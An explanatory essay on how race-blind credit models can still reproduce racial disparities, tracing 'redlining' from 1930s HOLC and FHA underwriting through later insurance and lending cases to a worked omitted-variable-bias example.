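# Redlining by Omission: How Predictive Models Reproduce Racial Disparities After Race and Its Correlates Are Removed

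## What does it mean for a model to redline?

Lenders decide many loan applications with predictive models, which are fitted to records of past loans and estimate how likely an applicant is to stop repaying. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, so they commonly delete race from the data before fitting the model. Even then, they may approve white applicants at a higher rate than Black applicants. Some researchers and critics call this result "redlining", after the practice in American housing finance of refusing or limiting credit to whole neighbourhoods, generally those where people of colour or poor people lived. The comparison is loose in one respect, because the original practice was openly racial, while a model that never receives race is more like the race-neutral lending rules that came later. The word also has two technical meanings, which suggest different remedies.

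The *FairBank case*, a classroom exercise, describes a fictional lender whose algorithm uses neither race nor gender and gives the same answer to a white and a Black applicant with the same data. Last year the bank approved 43% of all applicants, but 54% of the white ones and 32% of the Black ones. The remaining features may stand in for race, the model may ignore facts that would have shown some of the refused applicants to be safe borrowers, or the two groups may differ in how often they would repay. The approval rates are consistent with any of these explanations, alone or together.

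### The parts of a credit model

A *feature* is a piece of information about a person that a model takes as input, such as income, postcode or the number of late payments in the past two years. A *label* is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. For a lender, the label is usually whether a past borrower defaulted, meaning stopped repaying. The lender has features and labels for past borrowers but only features for a new applicant, whose label will not exist until the loan has run for some time.

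The lender uses these records to fit a *risk score*, here the estimated probability of default. An *approval threshold* turns the score into a decision. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $100 and a default costs it $900. On an applicant with default risk r, the lender expects to make 100(1 − r) − 900r = 100 − 1,000r dollars, which is positive when r is below 10%. This lender approves everyone who scores under 10% and refuses everyone above. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) generalize this calculation by giving each kind of right and wrong decision its own benefit or cost. They treat a single threshold, applied to the most accurate risk estimates available, as the natural starting point for fair decisions because it holds everyone to the same standard.

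*Calibration* means that people with the same risk score have the same rate of the outcome, whatever their race. If a credit score is calibrated, white and Black applicants with a score of 10% default equally often. This doesn't require the score to be accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that if a score r is calibrated in this sense, so is 1 − r, which ranks every applicant backwards, because people of both races with the same reversed score still default at the same rate.

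A *proxy* is a feature, or a combination of features, that carries information about race. Postcode is a proxy wherever neighbourhoods are segregated, and features that seem unrelated to race individually can carry this information together. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) distinguishes two sentences that people tend to treat as equivalent. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" is a claim about the world, that postcode and race are correlated. "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" is a claim about the model, and it requires at least that the score depends on postcode. According to Tschantz, there are so many ways to establish correlation that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and accuse many features of being proxies.

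In law, *disparate treatment* means deciding on the basis of race or of something chosen to stand for it. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) gives an example from lending. Some borrowers who lose their jobs can count on relatives to cover the mortgage, but a bank cannot easily tell which ones. If family support varies with ethnicity, the bank could predict default better by using ethnicity as a substitute, which would be profitable but illegal.

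A neutral rule has a *disparate impact* when it burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification. A lender that refuses every mortgage below $100,000 might turn away Black applicants more often, if they tend to buy cheaper homes, and the legal dispute would then be over the lender's reasons for the minimum. Corbett-Davies and Goel trace the doctrine to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion. The requirement kept out most Black employees and had little to do with job performance. The same disparity would have been lawful if the diploma had been necessary for the work.

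Machine-learning papers often drop that last condition. *On the Direction of Discrimination* (2018), for instance, applies "disparate impact" to any model that omits a sensitive attribute but whose predictions still vary with it through proxies such as income or education. Disparate impact in this sense is a statistical dependence, which does not by itself establish that anyone broke the law.

### Three kinds of deletion

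A lender that has "taken race out" of its model may have done any of three things.

A model may exclude race and nothing else, which makes it *race-blind*. Computer scientists also call this "fairness through unawareness" or "fairness through blindness". It guarantees identical scores only for applicants whose remaining features are identical, and those features may differ systematically by race.

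Developers may also have removed features correlated with race. *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013) gives the usual reasoning. Removing ethnicity from a bank's data achieves little when postal code predicts it very well, so one could remove postal code too. Kamiran and Calders call this procedure *suppression*. They drop the attributes that correlate most with the sensitive one and use the result as a baseline for judging more sophisticated methods. Deciding where to stop is difficult. Corbett-Davies and Goel observe that nearly every commonly used feature is at least partly correlated with group membership, and that many people would consider some strongly correlated features, such as education in hiring, a legitimate basis for a decision.

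The lender may instead have deleted individual facts that happen to be informative, such as income, credit history, or length of employment. It might do this without thinking about race at all, to save money or protect privacy. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that designers sometimes leave out important predictors through inexperience.

These acts are easy to confuse because one feature can fall under two of them. Income and postcode are both correlated with race in the United States, but income also distinguishes an applicant from the person next door, while postcode is the same for both. A compliance report that lists "postcode, income" as removed proxies groups two deletions that affect applicants quite differently.

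Two mechanisms can then preserve or widen a disparity. In the first, *proxies absorb the effect of race*. If race helped to predict the label in past data and the lender withholds it, the fitting procedure can give extra weight to features that correlate with race. Tschantz calls this "substituting", meaning that the model uses the proxy because the forbidden attribute is absent. The second is *coarsening*, in which the model loses the features that distinguish neighbours and gives them all the neighbourhood's average score. Deleting features correlated with race can reduce proxy absorption but cause coarsening if those features also distinguished individuals.

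### How the word entered machine learning

The phrase "red-lining effect" became established in the technical literature around 2010. Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer used it in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (2010), which presents ways to make a simple classifier's decisions independent of a sensitive attribute such as gender or race. The paper won a prize for its lasting influence ten years later, according to TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020). Kamiran and Calders use the same phrase for the finding that deleting the sensitive attribute does not always remove the discrimination, and they credit it to their own earlier paper.

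*Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) illustrates redlining with a lender whose model uses addresses but not race. If people of one race live in one area, the model's decisions can still be unfair. The paper also describes an experiment by Calders and Verwer on US census records, in which about 30% of the men and 11% of the women were in the high-income class, a gap of 19 percentage points. A naive Bayes classifier, which treats every feature as a separate piece of evidence about the class, predicted a gap of about 34 points with gender as an input and 28 points without it.

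Deleting gender narrowed the gap slightly but left it wider than in the census itself. Kamishima and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the indirect influence of gender through other features. Proxies are probably not the only cause, because the classifier had already exaggerated the gap when gender was an input. They blame that mainly on the tendency of classifiers to discard rare patterns, and high-earning women were rare in these records. That tendency may have persisted after the gender column was removed. The dataset, known as *Adult*, has since been used in many such tests. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that deleting gender from it left both the accuracy and the disparate impact of several algorithms almost unchanged.

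The appendix to *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), an informal "Catalog of Evils", lists redlining among several kinds of discrimination. The first is blatant explicit discrimination, in which someone checks whether a person belongs to a group and gives its members a worse outcome. The second is discrimination through *redundant encoding*, in which the protected attribute can be recovered from other features. Such an encoding can do harm even if no one knows it exists. For example, deleting the fields for sex and for "interested in men/women" from a Facebook profile almost surely does not hide that a man is gay, because an earlier study had predicted this from the sexual preferences of his male friends.

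Dwork and colleagues include redlining in a list of discriminatory practices, calling it "a well-known form of discrimination based on redundant encoding". They use the *Encyclopedia of Chicago*'s definition, "arbitrarily denying or limiting financial services to specific neighborhoods". The next entry generalises the practice to cutting off any segment of customers in which the protected group is over-represented, even if the group is a minority there. The list also includes practices that don't involve proxies, such as deliberately choosing the wrong members of a group so that the group builds up a bad record.

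Later papers continued to use "redlining" to mean discrimination through a proxy. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) treats race as the protected attribute, a loan as the decision and zip code as the attribute that "causes redlining". *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (2018) applies the term more broadly, calling any feature correlated with a protected attribute a "redline attribute", which would include income and education as well as zip code.

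Corbett-Davies and Goel have a different practice in mind, one they describe as closely related to historical redlining. In their example, a bank wants to refuse Black applicants without appearing to. Black and white applicants in the same zip code default at similar rates, but Black applicants live mostly in zip codes where defaults are relatively common. The bank scores everyone on zip code alone, ignoring income and credit history. Its scores are calibrated, since Black and white applicants with the same score default at similar rates, yet they let the bank refuse nearly every Black applicant. The bank also gives up profit, because it turns away people whose income and credit history would have shown them to be creditworthy. On Corbett-Davies and Goel's analysis, the strategy is discriminatory because of the information the bank ignored. A careless designer could produce much the same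 effect without intending to discriminate.

The historical practice supports either reading, because a lender who refused a whole neighbourhood was using it as a stand-in for its residents' race and also ignoring each resident's own record. The two readings lead to different remedies, however. Someone worried about proxies will want to remove the postcode, while someone worried about coarsening will want to add income and credit history, which a strict search for proxies might have removed.

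### When a gap shows neither mechanism

Suppose 6% of a lender's white applicants and 12% of its Black applicants would default, and the lender has a model that predicts every default correctly. Using it, the lender approves 94% of the white applicants and 88% of the Black applicants. The approval rates differ by six points even though the model makes no errors and leaves out no information that would improve its predictions. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* states the general rule that a model with no errors exactly reproduces the gap between groups in its training data.

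Real models make errors, but if their estimates are accurate given the features they have, the average estimated risk in a group equals that group's overall rate of the outcome, whatever the features are. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. Choosing other features would change how widely the individual estimates spread around those averages, and so move people across a threshold, but it would not bring the averages together. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past social and economic discrimination produced such differences, but deny that this makes the individual estimates wrong.

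Their argument depends on the absence of *label bias*, which is systematic error in the label as a measure of the outcome that matters. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor drug offences. They use arrests for violent crime because they regard those as less exposed to the problem. Default is a cleaner label than arrest in one way, since the borrower either repaid or did not, but a lender only observes it for the people to whom it lent. Kamishima and colleagues describe a bank that has long refused minority applicants without assessing them. Its records therefore contain few minority borrowers on whom to base estimates, and this fault is hard to detect from the training data alone.

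## How did historical redlining work, and how race-neutral was it?

The federal redlining of the 1930s was not race-neutral. Two agencies created to repair the mortgage market during the Depression rated neighbourhoods partly by the race of their residents and wrote the racial criteria into their forms and manuals. Rules that did not mention race became a main subject of dispute after 1968, when the Fair Housing Act banned racial discrimination in housing.

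### How the two agencies rated neighbourhoods

The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) began work in 1933. It bought mortgages that homeowners were struggling to repay and offered the owners easier terms. By 1936 it had bought a tenth of all non-farm mortgages in the country, according to *Searching for the Origins of Redlining of Black Neighborhoods* (2021), a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. In the second half of the decade it also drew maps that graded city neighbourhoods by lending risk. Green marked the best areas (grade A), blue the next best (B), yellow those in decline (C) and red those it considered hazardous (D). Local appraisers recorded the age, condition and price of the buildings, the occupations and incomes of the residents, and the shares who were Black or foreign-born, then used their judgement to choose a grade. Black households lived mostly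 in areas graded D.

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insured private lenders against default and used a formula to decide which mortgages to insure. Under the FHA's *Underwriting Manual* (1938), a valuator, the employee who inspected the property and its surroundings, scored the location from 1 to 5 on each of eight features. The agency weighted these scores to give a total out of 100.

| Feature | Maximum points | What the valuator assessed | Explicit racial instruction |
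|---|---|---|---|
| Relative economic stability | 40 | Occupations and incomes of the neighbours | None |
| Protection from adverse influences | 20 | Zoning, deed restrictions, physical barriers, nearby development | Look for "incompatible" racial groups nearby and predict whether they will move in |
| Freedom from special hazards | 5 | Floods, traffic, fire, subsidence | None |
| Civic, social and commercial centres | 5 | Schools, shops, churches, parks | Treat the area as less desirable if many pupils at the school are of an "incompatible" race |
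| Transportation | 10 | Cost, frequency and speed of services | None |
| Utilities and conveniences | 5 | Water, sewers, paving, street lighting | None |
| Taxes and special assessments | 5 | Burden compared with competing areas | None |
| Appeal | 10 | Scenery, layout, social attractiveness | Treat neighbours with similar "racial characteristics" as an attraction |

Three of the eight features explicitly included race, and together they were worth 35 of the 100 points. Suppose a valuator rates a location 4 out of 5 on every feature, in a city where the first feature is worth at most 30 points. (The chief valuator set this maximum for each city, between 10 and 40, according to the strength of the local economy.) The location scores 72. If the valuator then learns that Black families live nearby and that their children attend the local school, he might lower his ratings on the three racial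 features from 4 to 2. The total drops by 14 points to 58, although the houses, the streets and the neighbours' incomes have not changed.

The valuator could also mark a feature "Reject", and a single "Reject" obliged him to recommend refusing the application, whatever the other scores. The Federal Housing Administration told valuators not to hesitate to use this mark where a location had little protection from adverse influences. Hills, ravines and wide parkways counted in a location's favour because they could keep out business, "lower class occupancy, and inharmonious racial groups". In the manual's 1936 edition, reproduced in the Federal Housing Administration's *Excerpts from FHA Underwriting Manual* (1936), a college campus could serve the same purpose.

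The agency justified all this as prediction. Valuators had to forecast the risk at a location over the next twenty to twenty-five years, and the manual included the general principle that a change in the race or class of the occupants "generally contributes to instability and a decline in values". It had no figures on mortgage defaults to support this claim. Valuators also had to compare a location with others in the same price range, unless "racial aspects" put them in separate markets, so a Black neighbourhood and a white one with identical house prices might not count as competitors.

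The FHA also recommended that developers of new subdivisions write deed restrictions barring occupancy of houses "except by the race for which they are intended". Most undeveloped subdivisions scored too low for insurance unless the developer met certain conditions, which commonly included restrictive covenants. Developers who wanted insured mortgages for their buyers therefore had a financial reason to write segregation into the deeds, and their subdivisions would then match the agency's idea of a stable neighbourhood.

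Economic criteria also strongly affected the ratings, and some would have carried racial information even if the agency had deleted every reference to race. For the 40-point feature, valuators ranked neighbourhoods by their residents' jobs. Labourers ranked lowest, then semi-skilled workers and junior clerks, then mechanics and office workers, then foremen and chief clerks. Junior executives ranked highest, above senior executives, who would find it harder to replace their incomes if they lost their jobs. Employers in the 1930s kept most Black workers out of the better-paid jobs on this scale, so a valuator who followed it would have marked down most Black neighbourhoods without considering race.

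The agency also assessed the individual borrower on a separate 100-point scale covering character, motives, job security, debts and income, and its staff checked bank balances and salaries. Race affected the score for motivation, which was worth up to 25 points. A buyer moving to a place inhabited by "a class or race of people" that might weaken his interest in the property received a lower score and could be refused on that ground alone. The agency advised a smaller penalty for a buyer who already lived in similar surroundings.

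A good borrower could not make up for a rejected location and might never get a full assessment. The preliminary examiner, who sorted new applications, had maps on which the Federal Housing Administration's valuation staff had outlined "ineligible areas". The agency told staff to take great care in outlining downtown reject areas, which included slums and blighted districts, to avoid unfair decisions. It also told examiners not to reject borderline locations at this stage. In other cases, though, an examiner could recommend refusing a family's application because of the address.

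### How much did the maps matter?

The HOLC maps are the best-known documents of redlining, and economists disagree about how much effect they had. A simple comparison of red and green areas cannot settle the question, because appraisers gave low grades to neighbourhoods that were already poor and segregated, and many of those might have declined anyway.

One approach is to compare adjoining areas on either side of a boundary between HOLC grades, as Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder did in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*. Even neighbouring streets may have differed before the appraisers arrived, perhaps because the appraisers drew the line where a railway already divided two communities. The economists therefore also needed boundaries that resembled the real ones but did not separate two HOLC grades. Aaronson, Hartley and colleagues describe this control group as boundaries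 with "statistically similar preexisting differences" in a later paper, *The Long-Run Effects of the 1930s Redlining Maps on Children*, which follows children from the 1940 census into adulthood.

As an invented example, suppose that in 1930 home ownership is 5 percentage points lower on the D side of the real boundaries and on one side of the comparison boundaries. By 1960 the gap is 9 points at the real boundaries and 6 points at the comparison boundaries. This suggests that the gap at the real boundaries would have reached about 6 points without the map, so the map's estimated effect is 3 points. The estimate depends on the assumption that both gaps would have changed by the same amount without the map.

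Aaronson and his co-authors also used places where the appraisers had been careless. Chicago Magazine describes small "islands" of C-type streets inside large D areas. Mapmakers drawing large zones could not easily grade every few blocks separately, so some streets may have received a lower grade than their condition warranted. The researchers also compared cities on either side of the population cutoff that determined whether the HOLC drew a map.

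The boundary method and the population cutoff gave broadly similar results. The maps reduced home ownership, house values and rents in later decades and increased segregation. Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder studied 149 cities in *Long Term Effects of the 1930s HOLC Redlining Maps*. In a summary of that research, they roughly estimate that redlining could account for 40 to 50% of the house-value gap they studied. That is a large effect, but the estimate deserves less weight than the direction of the results, on which the two methods agree.

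Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2021), in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, challenge the idea that the HOLC maps steered federal lending. They conclude that the maps had little effect on where either the HOLC or the FHA did business. The HOLC lent broadly in the neighbourhoods that its own maps marked as risky, and to Black homeowners. The FHA avoided such neighbourhoods before the HOLC had made its maps, and its pattern of insurance barely changed afterwards. It used its own method, based on block-level information from the census and relief programmes. A related study by Price Fishback and three other economists, summarized by the NBER, found that Black households in Northern cities already lived mainly in distressed areas years before the mapping, so on that account the maps locked in an existing pattern but did not create it.

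These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Fishback and colleagues measured the activity of two federal programmes, while Aaronson and colleagues measured what later happened to neighbourhoods. Private lenders could have reacted to the maps even if the federal agencies did not. Alternatively, the FHA may have excluded many of the same blocks under its own system, so neighbourhoods could have diverged along the HOLC lines even if the FHA never consulted the HOLC maps. This second explanation accounts less well for the comparison between mapped and unmapped cities, because the FHA's stated policy was not to exclude entire cities and towns, and it presumably rated neighbourhoods on both sides of the population cutoff.

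The FHA's own instructions and insurance record are strong evidence that it practised racial redlining. It is much less certain how much extra damage the HOLC maps did. *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (Chicago Fed, 2022), by some of the same economists as the 2021 paper on both programmes, notes that accounts of federal redlining typically blame the two agencies together. The FHA's system, with its weights, thresholds and list of inputs, is the better 1930s precedent for a scoring system.

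### Rules that left race out

After the Fair Housing Act and, in the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders and insurers could not lawfully refuse customers because of race. They could still decide where to do business, which houses to accept and which sales to reward. Each of these decisions could closely follow racial lines without mentioning race.

*Lending territories* are the clearest descendant of the redlining map. In 1992 the federal government brought its first discrimination case against a mortgage lender, the Atlanta savings institution Decatur Federal. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Decatur Federal Savings and Loan Association* alleges that when the lender defined the area it would serve in 1979, as the Community Reinvestment Act required, it left out more than 76% of the Black residents of Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta. Its boundary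 in the county allegedly followed, for the most part, two railway lines that had historically separated Black neighbourhoods from white ones.

The government also presented evidence about branches, advertising and sales. Decatur Federal opened its Glendale branch when the surrounding neighbourhood was 3% Black and closed it when the neighbourhood was 85% Black. Its sales staff mostly visited white-owned estate agencies. It made 1,225 mortgages in the Atlanta region in 1990, 33 of them in census tracts where at least half the residents were Black. About 6% of the roughly 24,300 applications it processed from 1985 to 1990 came from Black applicants.

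Black applicants who did apply were also refused more often:

| Year | Black applicants rejected | White applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 43% | 14% |
| 1989 | 38% | 9% |
| 1990 | 26% | 10% |

As with FairBank's approval rates, rejection rates alone do not show discrimination. The government said that the gap remained after it allowed for income, credit history, net worth, debts, employment and education. It also alleged that staff helped white applicants repair weak applications but did not consistently do the same for Black applicants, which would be disparate treatment rather than the effect of a neutral rule. No court tested these claims. In the consent decree, a settlement that a judge enforces, the Justice Department recorded that Decatur Federal "categorically denies" the allegations. The lender agreed to extend its territory to all of Fulton County. It also agreed to pay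 $1 million to 48 rejected Black applicants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1992).

*Loan size* can have a similar effect. A minimum loan amount, such as the $100,000 floor in the earlier example, excludes buyers of cheap houses outright. Decatur Federal's pay system had a milder effect. Its account executives earned a percentage of each loan. At a rate of 0.5%, for instance, they would earn $750 on a $150,000 mortgage and $250 on a $50,000 one, for much the same work. This gave them a reason to avoid neighbourhoods with low prices without being told to. Under the settlement the lender promised incentives for loans of $50,000 or less, such as a 1% commission or a flat $100 bonus.

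*The age and value of a house* mattered most in insurance. Mortgage lenders usually require borrowers to insure the property, so a family that cannot buy insurance often cannot buy the house. In the 1990s the federal government challenged the eligibility rules of Nationwide, a large insurer. According to the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance Company*, the company considered a home's age, its market value, and the ratio of that value to the cost of rebuilding. The government alleged that these rules made insurance unavailable or less valuable in minority neighbourhoods, and that Nationwide used them deliberately to limit its business there. Nationwide denied discriminating and said it had legitimate business reasons for the rules. It settled in 1997 without any finding by a court.

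The ratio rule is the least obvious of these. A house that would sell for $35,000 but cost $70,000 to rebuild has a ratio of 50%. An insurer that agrees to rebuild it is promising twice what the owner could get by selling, and may reasonably worry that the owner has less reason to prevent a fire. Another insurer, American Family, required a ratio of at least 80% for a policy that paid full replacement cost. Construction costs vary much less across a city than house prices do, so such a rule excludes the neighbourhoods where prices are lowest. Where segregation and past refusals of credit have lowered prices, they have lowered the ratio too.

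The Justice Department and private plaintiffs sued the insurer American Family over its business in Milwaukee. The Justice Department alleged that the company's managers had told agents, with maps and "red flag" documents, to avoid the area where the city's Black residents lived. It also challenged rules that did not mention race. In 1990 about 41% of the company's policies in majority-Black census tracts paid only for repairs, compared with about 6% in majority-white tracts. The company's best policy, Gold Star, was aimed at homes built after 1950 and worth more than $40,000.

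The Gold Star figures roughly separate the effect of the neutral rule from other causes. Among insured homes that were new and valuable enough to meet both criteria, more than half of those in white tracts had the Gold Star policy, but only 20% of those in Black tracts did. Age and value cannot explain that difference, because all of these homes met both criteria. Other possible causes include the agents' conduct, the company's other criteria and the customers' own choices. The comparison comes from a complaint, and the government did not have to prove it.

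The Justice Department (1995) announced that American Family would pay more than $16 million. As with Nationwide, there was no finding of fact. Under the Justice Department's *United States of America v. American Family Mutual Insurance Company*, the company dropped its minimum value and its 80% rule in Milwaukee County. If the owner bought enough coverage, the house in the example could then qualify for a standard replacement policy, which required a ratio of only 40%.

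The one important court ruling in the case concerned the narrower question of whether the Fair Housing Act covers insurance. A trial judge had dismissed part of the private lawsuit because he thought it did not. A federal appeals court reversed him in October 1992, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal the following year, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *U.S. v. American Family Mutual Insurance Company*. In the appeals court's opinion, *NAACP v. American Family Mutual Insurance Company*, Judge Frank Easterbrook (1992) defined redlining as refusing cover to the residents of certain areas or charging them more for it, a definition that does not include race. Because the case had not yet reached the evidence stage, the court assumed that the plaintiffs could prove intentional discrimination. It did not decide whether a neutral rule with a racial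 effect would also be unlawful.

Easterbrook nevertheless defended sorting customers by risk. If an insurer sold life insurance to people aged 25 and 65 at a single price, the young would find it too expensive and drop out, leaving the old to pay a price that suited their age. Insurers therefore want many variables that divide customers into groups with similar risks. "Risk discrimination is not race discrimination", he wrote, but he accepted that the two can produce the same categories. A high price for fire insurance in an inner-city neighbourhood might reflect arson or racial hostility, and an outsider may struggle to tell which. He noted that the outcome of such cases would often depend on which side had to prove its explanation.

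Nationwide's settlement shows how an insurer can replace crude stand-ins with facts about the particular house. The company agreed to inspect the condition of a home's wiring and plumbing and ignore their age. It stopped counting a vacant house next door against an applicant unless an inspection found a specific hazard, and it deleted vague criteria such as "pride of ownership". Nationwide also planned to start using credit history to decide whom to insure, though not to set prices. The Justice Department did not endorse this, and required the company to keep records so that the government could check for discrimination.

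Old house-age rules took time to disappear. In 2001, the insurer Farmers settled an Ohio lawsuit that grew out of complaints by two Black women in the Toledo area, who said it had refused them replacement policies because their homes were built before 1950 (Insurance Journal, 2001). Farmers agreed to spend $3 million on grants and low-interest loans for housing and to pay $1.3 million to a state commission and two housing groups.

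### What a model shares with these systems

The FHA's treatment of income shows how an area average can replace a fact about a person. Valuators scored a location by the typical occupation of its residents, and the incomes of atypical residents could change the score only slightly. A senior clerk on a street of labourers therefore got the labourers' score on the most important feature. A credit model that receives his postcode but not his income coarsens his data in a similar way. The FHA also collected each borrower's income and debts, so it was less extreme than the imaginary bank in the previous section that scored applicants on zip code alone, but those facts could not save an application if the location had failed.

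A model can also inherit the racial pattern in inputs that look neutral, such as house age or the ratio of price to rebuilding cost. Some of these inputs partly result from earlier refusals to insure. In the Nationwide case, the Justice Department described a spiral in which an owner without enough insurance cannot rebuild after a fire, the empty shell lowers the value of the houses around it, and the lower values make those houses harder to insure. A model trained on records from such a neighbourhood would learn that its low-value houses are poor risks, and the company's own past decisions could be part of the reason.

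Rules of this kind are easier to find in a manual than in a model. An investigator could read the age limit in Nationwide's guidelines and ask the company to remove it. A fitted model might reach much the same decisions by giving small weights to dozens of features, none of which looks like an age limit. But the model's developers can test whether each feature helps to predict default, whereas the FHA's officials used their own judgement to assign 20 points to protection from adverse influences.

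Unlike race-blind models, redlining in the 1930s used race explicitly. FHA valuators looked for Black residents and lowered the score because they found them. A race-blind model contains no such instruction, and its developers may not want to exclude anyone. But neutral wording does not prove innocent motives. In the cases against Decatur Federal, Nationwide and American Family, the government alleged that the companies discriminated intentionally, partly by using neutral criteria.

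It also usually fails on the denial of service to whole areas. Suppose the lender from the previous section, which approves anyone with a default risk below 10%, uses a model that adds 3 percentage points for living in a certain postcode. An applicant whose other features indicate a 5% risk scores 8% and still gets the loan, while one at 8% scores 11% and is rejected. The postcode leads the lender to reject only some residents, whereas an FHA "Reject" would have stopped both applications.

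A lender with a race-blind model can still exclude an area, because a model scores only the people who apply. Decatur Federal's territory, branches and advertising took effect before anyone applied. Removing race from its underwriting, or even replacing its underwriters with a perfectly accurate model, would not have helped the families south of the railway who never applied.

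## Why do disparities survive when race is deleted?

A race-blind model can still score Black and white applicants differently, partly because of proxy absorption, in which features correlated with race gain extra weight when race is missing. In a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results, a few lines of algebra give the size of this effect.

### What happens to the other weights

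Suppose that default among a lender's past borrowers follows the rule

y = a + bx + cr

where y is the probability of default, x is a feature and r is race, coded 1 for Black and 0 for white borrowers. The constant a is the risk of a white borrower for whom x is zero. The weight b is the rise in risk when x goes up by one and race stays the same. The weight c is the difference in risk between a Black and a white borrower with the same x.

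The lender now deletes r. Race may still be partly predictable from x, so one can write

r = m + dx + e

where m is the share of Black borrowers when x is zero, d is the rise in that share when x goes up by one, and e is the part of race that x cannot predict. Putting this expression for r into the first equation gives

y = (a + cm) + (b + cd)x + ce

The last term is uncorrelated with x, so a model that has only x cannot use it, and the weight on x becomes b + cd. Economists call the added amount, cd, *omitted-variable bias*. It is zero if race adds nothing to the prediction once x is known (c = 0) or if x is unrelated to race (d = 0). "Bias" here means a departure from b, not prejudice or a mistake in the fitting. The fitting procedure arrives at b + cd because it is the most accurate weight for predicting from x alone.

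### Two districts

A lender has 100 applicants in each of two districts. South has 80 Black and 20 white applicants, and North has 20 Black and 80 white. In the lender's records, 20% of Black and 10% of white borrowers defaulted in both districts. A model that uses both race and district (x = 1 for South, 0 for North) therefore gives district a weight b of 0 and being Black a weight c of 10 percentage points. The difference d between the Black shares of applicants in South and North is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the lender deletes race, the weight on district rises from 0 to 10 × 0.6 = 6 points.

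| Applicants | Number | Recorded default rate | Score with race | Score without race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, South | 80 | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| White, South | 20 | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| Black, North | 20 | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| White, North | 80 | 10% | 10% | 12% |

Suppose the lender approves everyone who scores below 16%. With race in the model, it approves all white applicants and no Black applicants. Without race, it approves everyone in North and no one in South, or 20% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants. Deleting race narrows the gap in approval rates from 100 percentage points to 60, and the gap in average scores from 10 points to 3.6 (16.8% for Black applicants and 13.2% for white applicants).

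The race-blind scores are no longer calibrated for each race. Among applicants who score 18%, Black borrowers default twice as often as white ones. A group's average score matches its actual default rate only if the model is calibrated for that group, and here the model understates the risk of Black applicants and overstates that of white applicants. These errors change the decisions for applicants who live among the other race. Twenty white applicants in South lose loans they would have received, and twenty Black applicants in North gain loans they would not have.

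The degree of segregation determines how much of the disparity survives. If every Black applicant lived in South and every white one in North, d would be 1, district would gain the full 10 points, and deleting race would change nobody's score. If both districts were half Black, d would be 0 and everyone would score 15% and get a loan. The lender could get the same result in the segregated city by deleting district as well as race. This works because district is useful here only as a stand-in for race, whereas the features in a real credit file usually have predictive value of their own.

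### Why did race predict default at all?

Race does not itself cause missed payments, so the 10-point difference must come from something else that differs by race and that the lender recorded badly or not at all. At least three explanations are possible, and they require different corrections.

The lender may not have measured wealth. Two borrowers with the same salary have different risks of default if one has savings to cover six months of payments and the other has none. If Black borrowers had less in savings on average, race would predict default in a model that included income but not savings. Asking about savings would reduce c.

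Black borrowers may also have had worse loans. A 30-year mortgage of $200,000 costs about $1,200 a month at 6% interest and about $1,470 at 8%. If the lender charged otherwise similar Black borrowers the higher rate, more of them would default because of the higher payments. The model would then attribute to the borrowers a risk that the lender created.

Finally, the records may be wrong. Suppose that 20% of both groups fell three months behind, but the lender's staff renegotiated with half of the white borrowers who fell behind and never recorded those cases as defaults. The records would show 20% and 10%, as in the example, even though both groups had the same difficulty paying. Deleting race would not remove this label bias, because South residents would still receive a 6-point penalty caused by the lender's own conduct. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory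 Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, likewise warn that fairness tests that take recorded outcomes as given can perpetuate any discrimination that shaped the records.

### Two sources of the remaining gap

Most features predict default to some extent for reasons unrelated to race, and they are also distributed differently between the groups. In a race-blind model with one feature, x, the gap between the groups' average scores is (b + cd) × D, where D is the difference between the groups' average values of x. The bD part comes from the feature's own connection with default, and the cdD part comes from its acting as a proxy for race.

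Suppose a lender has 100 Black and 100 white applicants, and x indicates whether an applicant paid a bill late last year, as 60 of the Black and 40 of the white applicants did. A late payment raises the risk of default by 10 points for both races, and Black applicants are 5 points riskier for reasons the lender has not measured. The share of Black applicants is 60% among late payers and 40% among the others, so d is 0.2. Deleting race raises the weight on late payment from 10 points to 11, and the average scores differ by 11 × 0.2 = 2.2 points. The higher rate of late payment accounts for 2 of these points, and proxy absorption for only 0.2. In the two-district example, b was zero and the whole gap of 3.6 points came from proxy absorption.

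*Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) distinguishes features by their causal roles. In its example, hair colour depends on race but has no effect on repayment, so a lender who uses it is using "a noisy version" of race. A credit rating also carries information about race, but it still predicts repayment among applicants of the same race.

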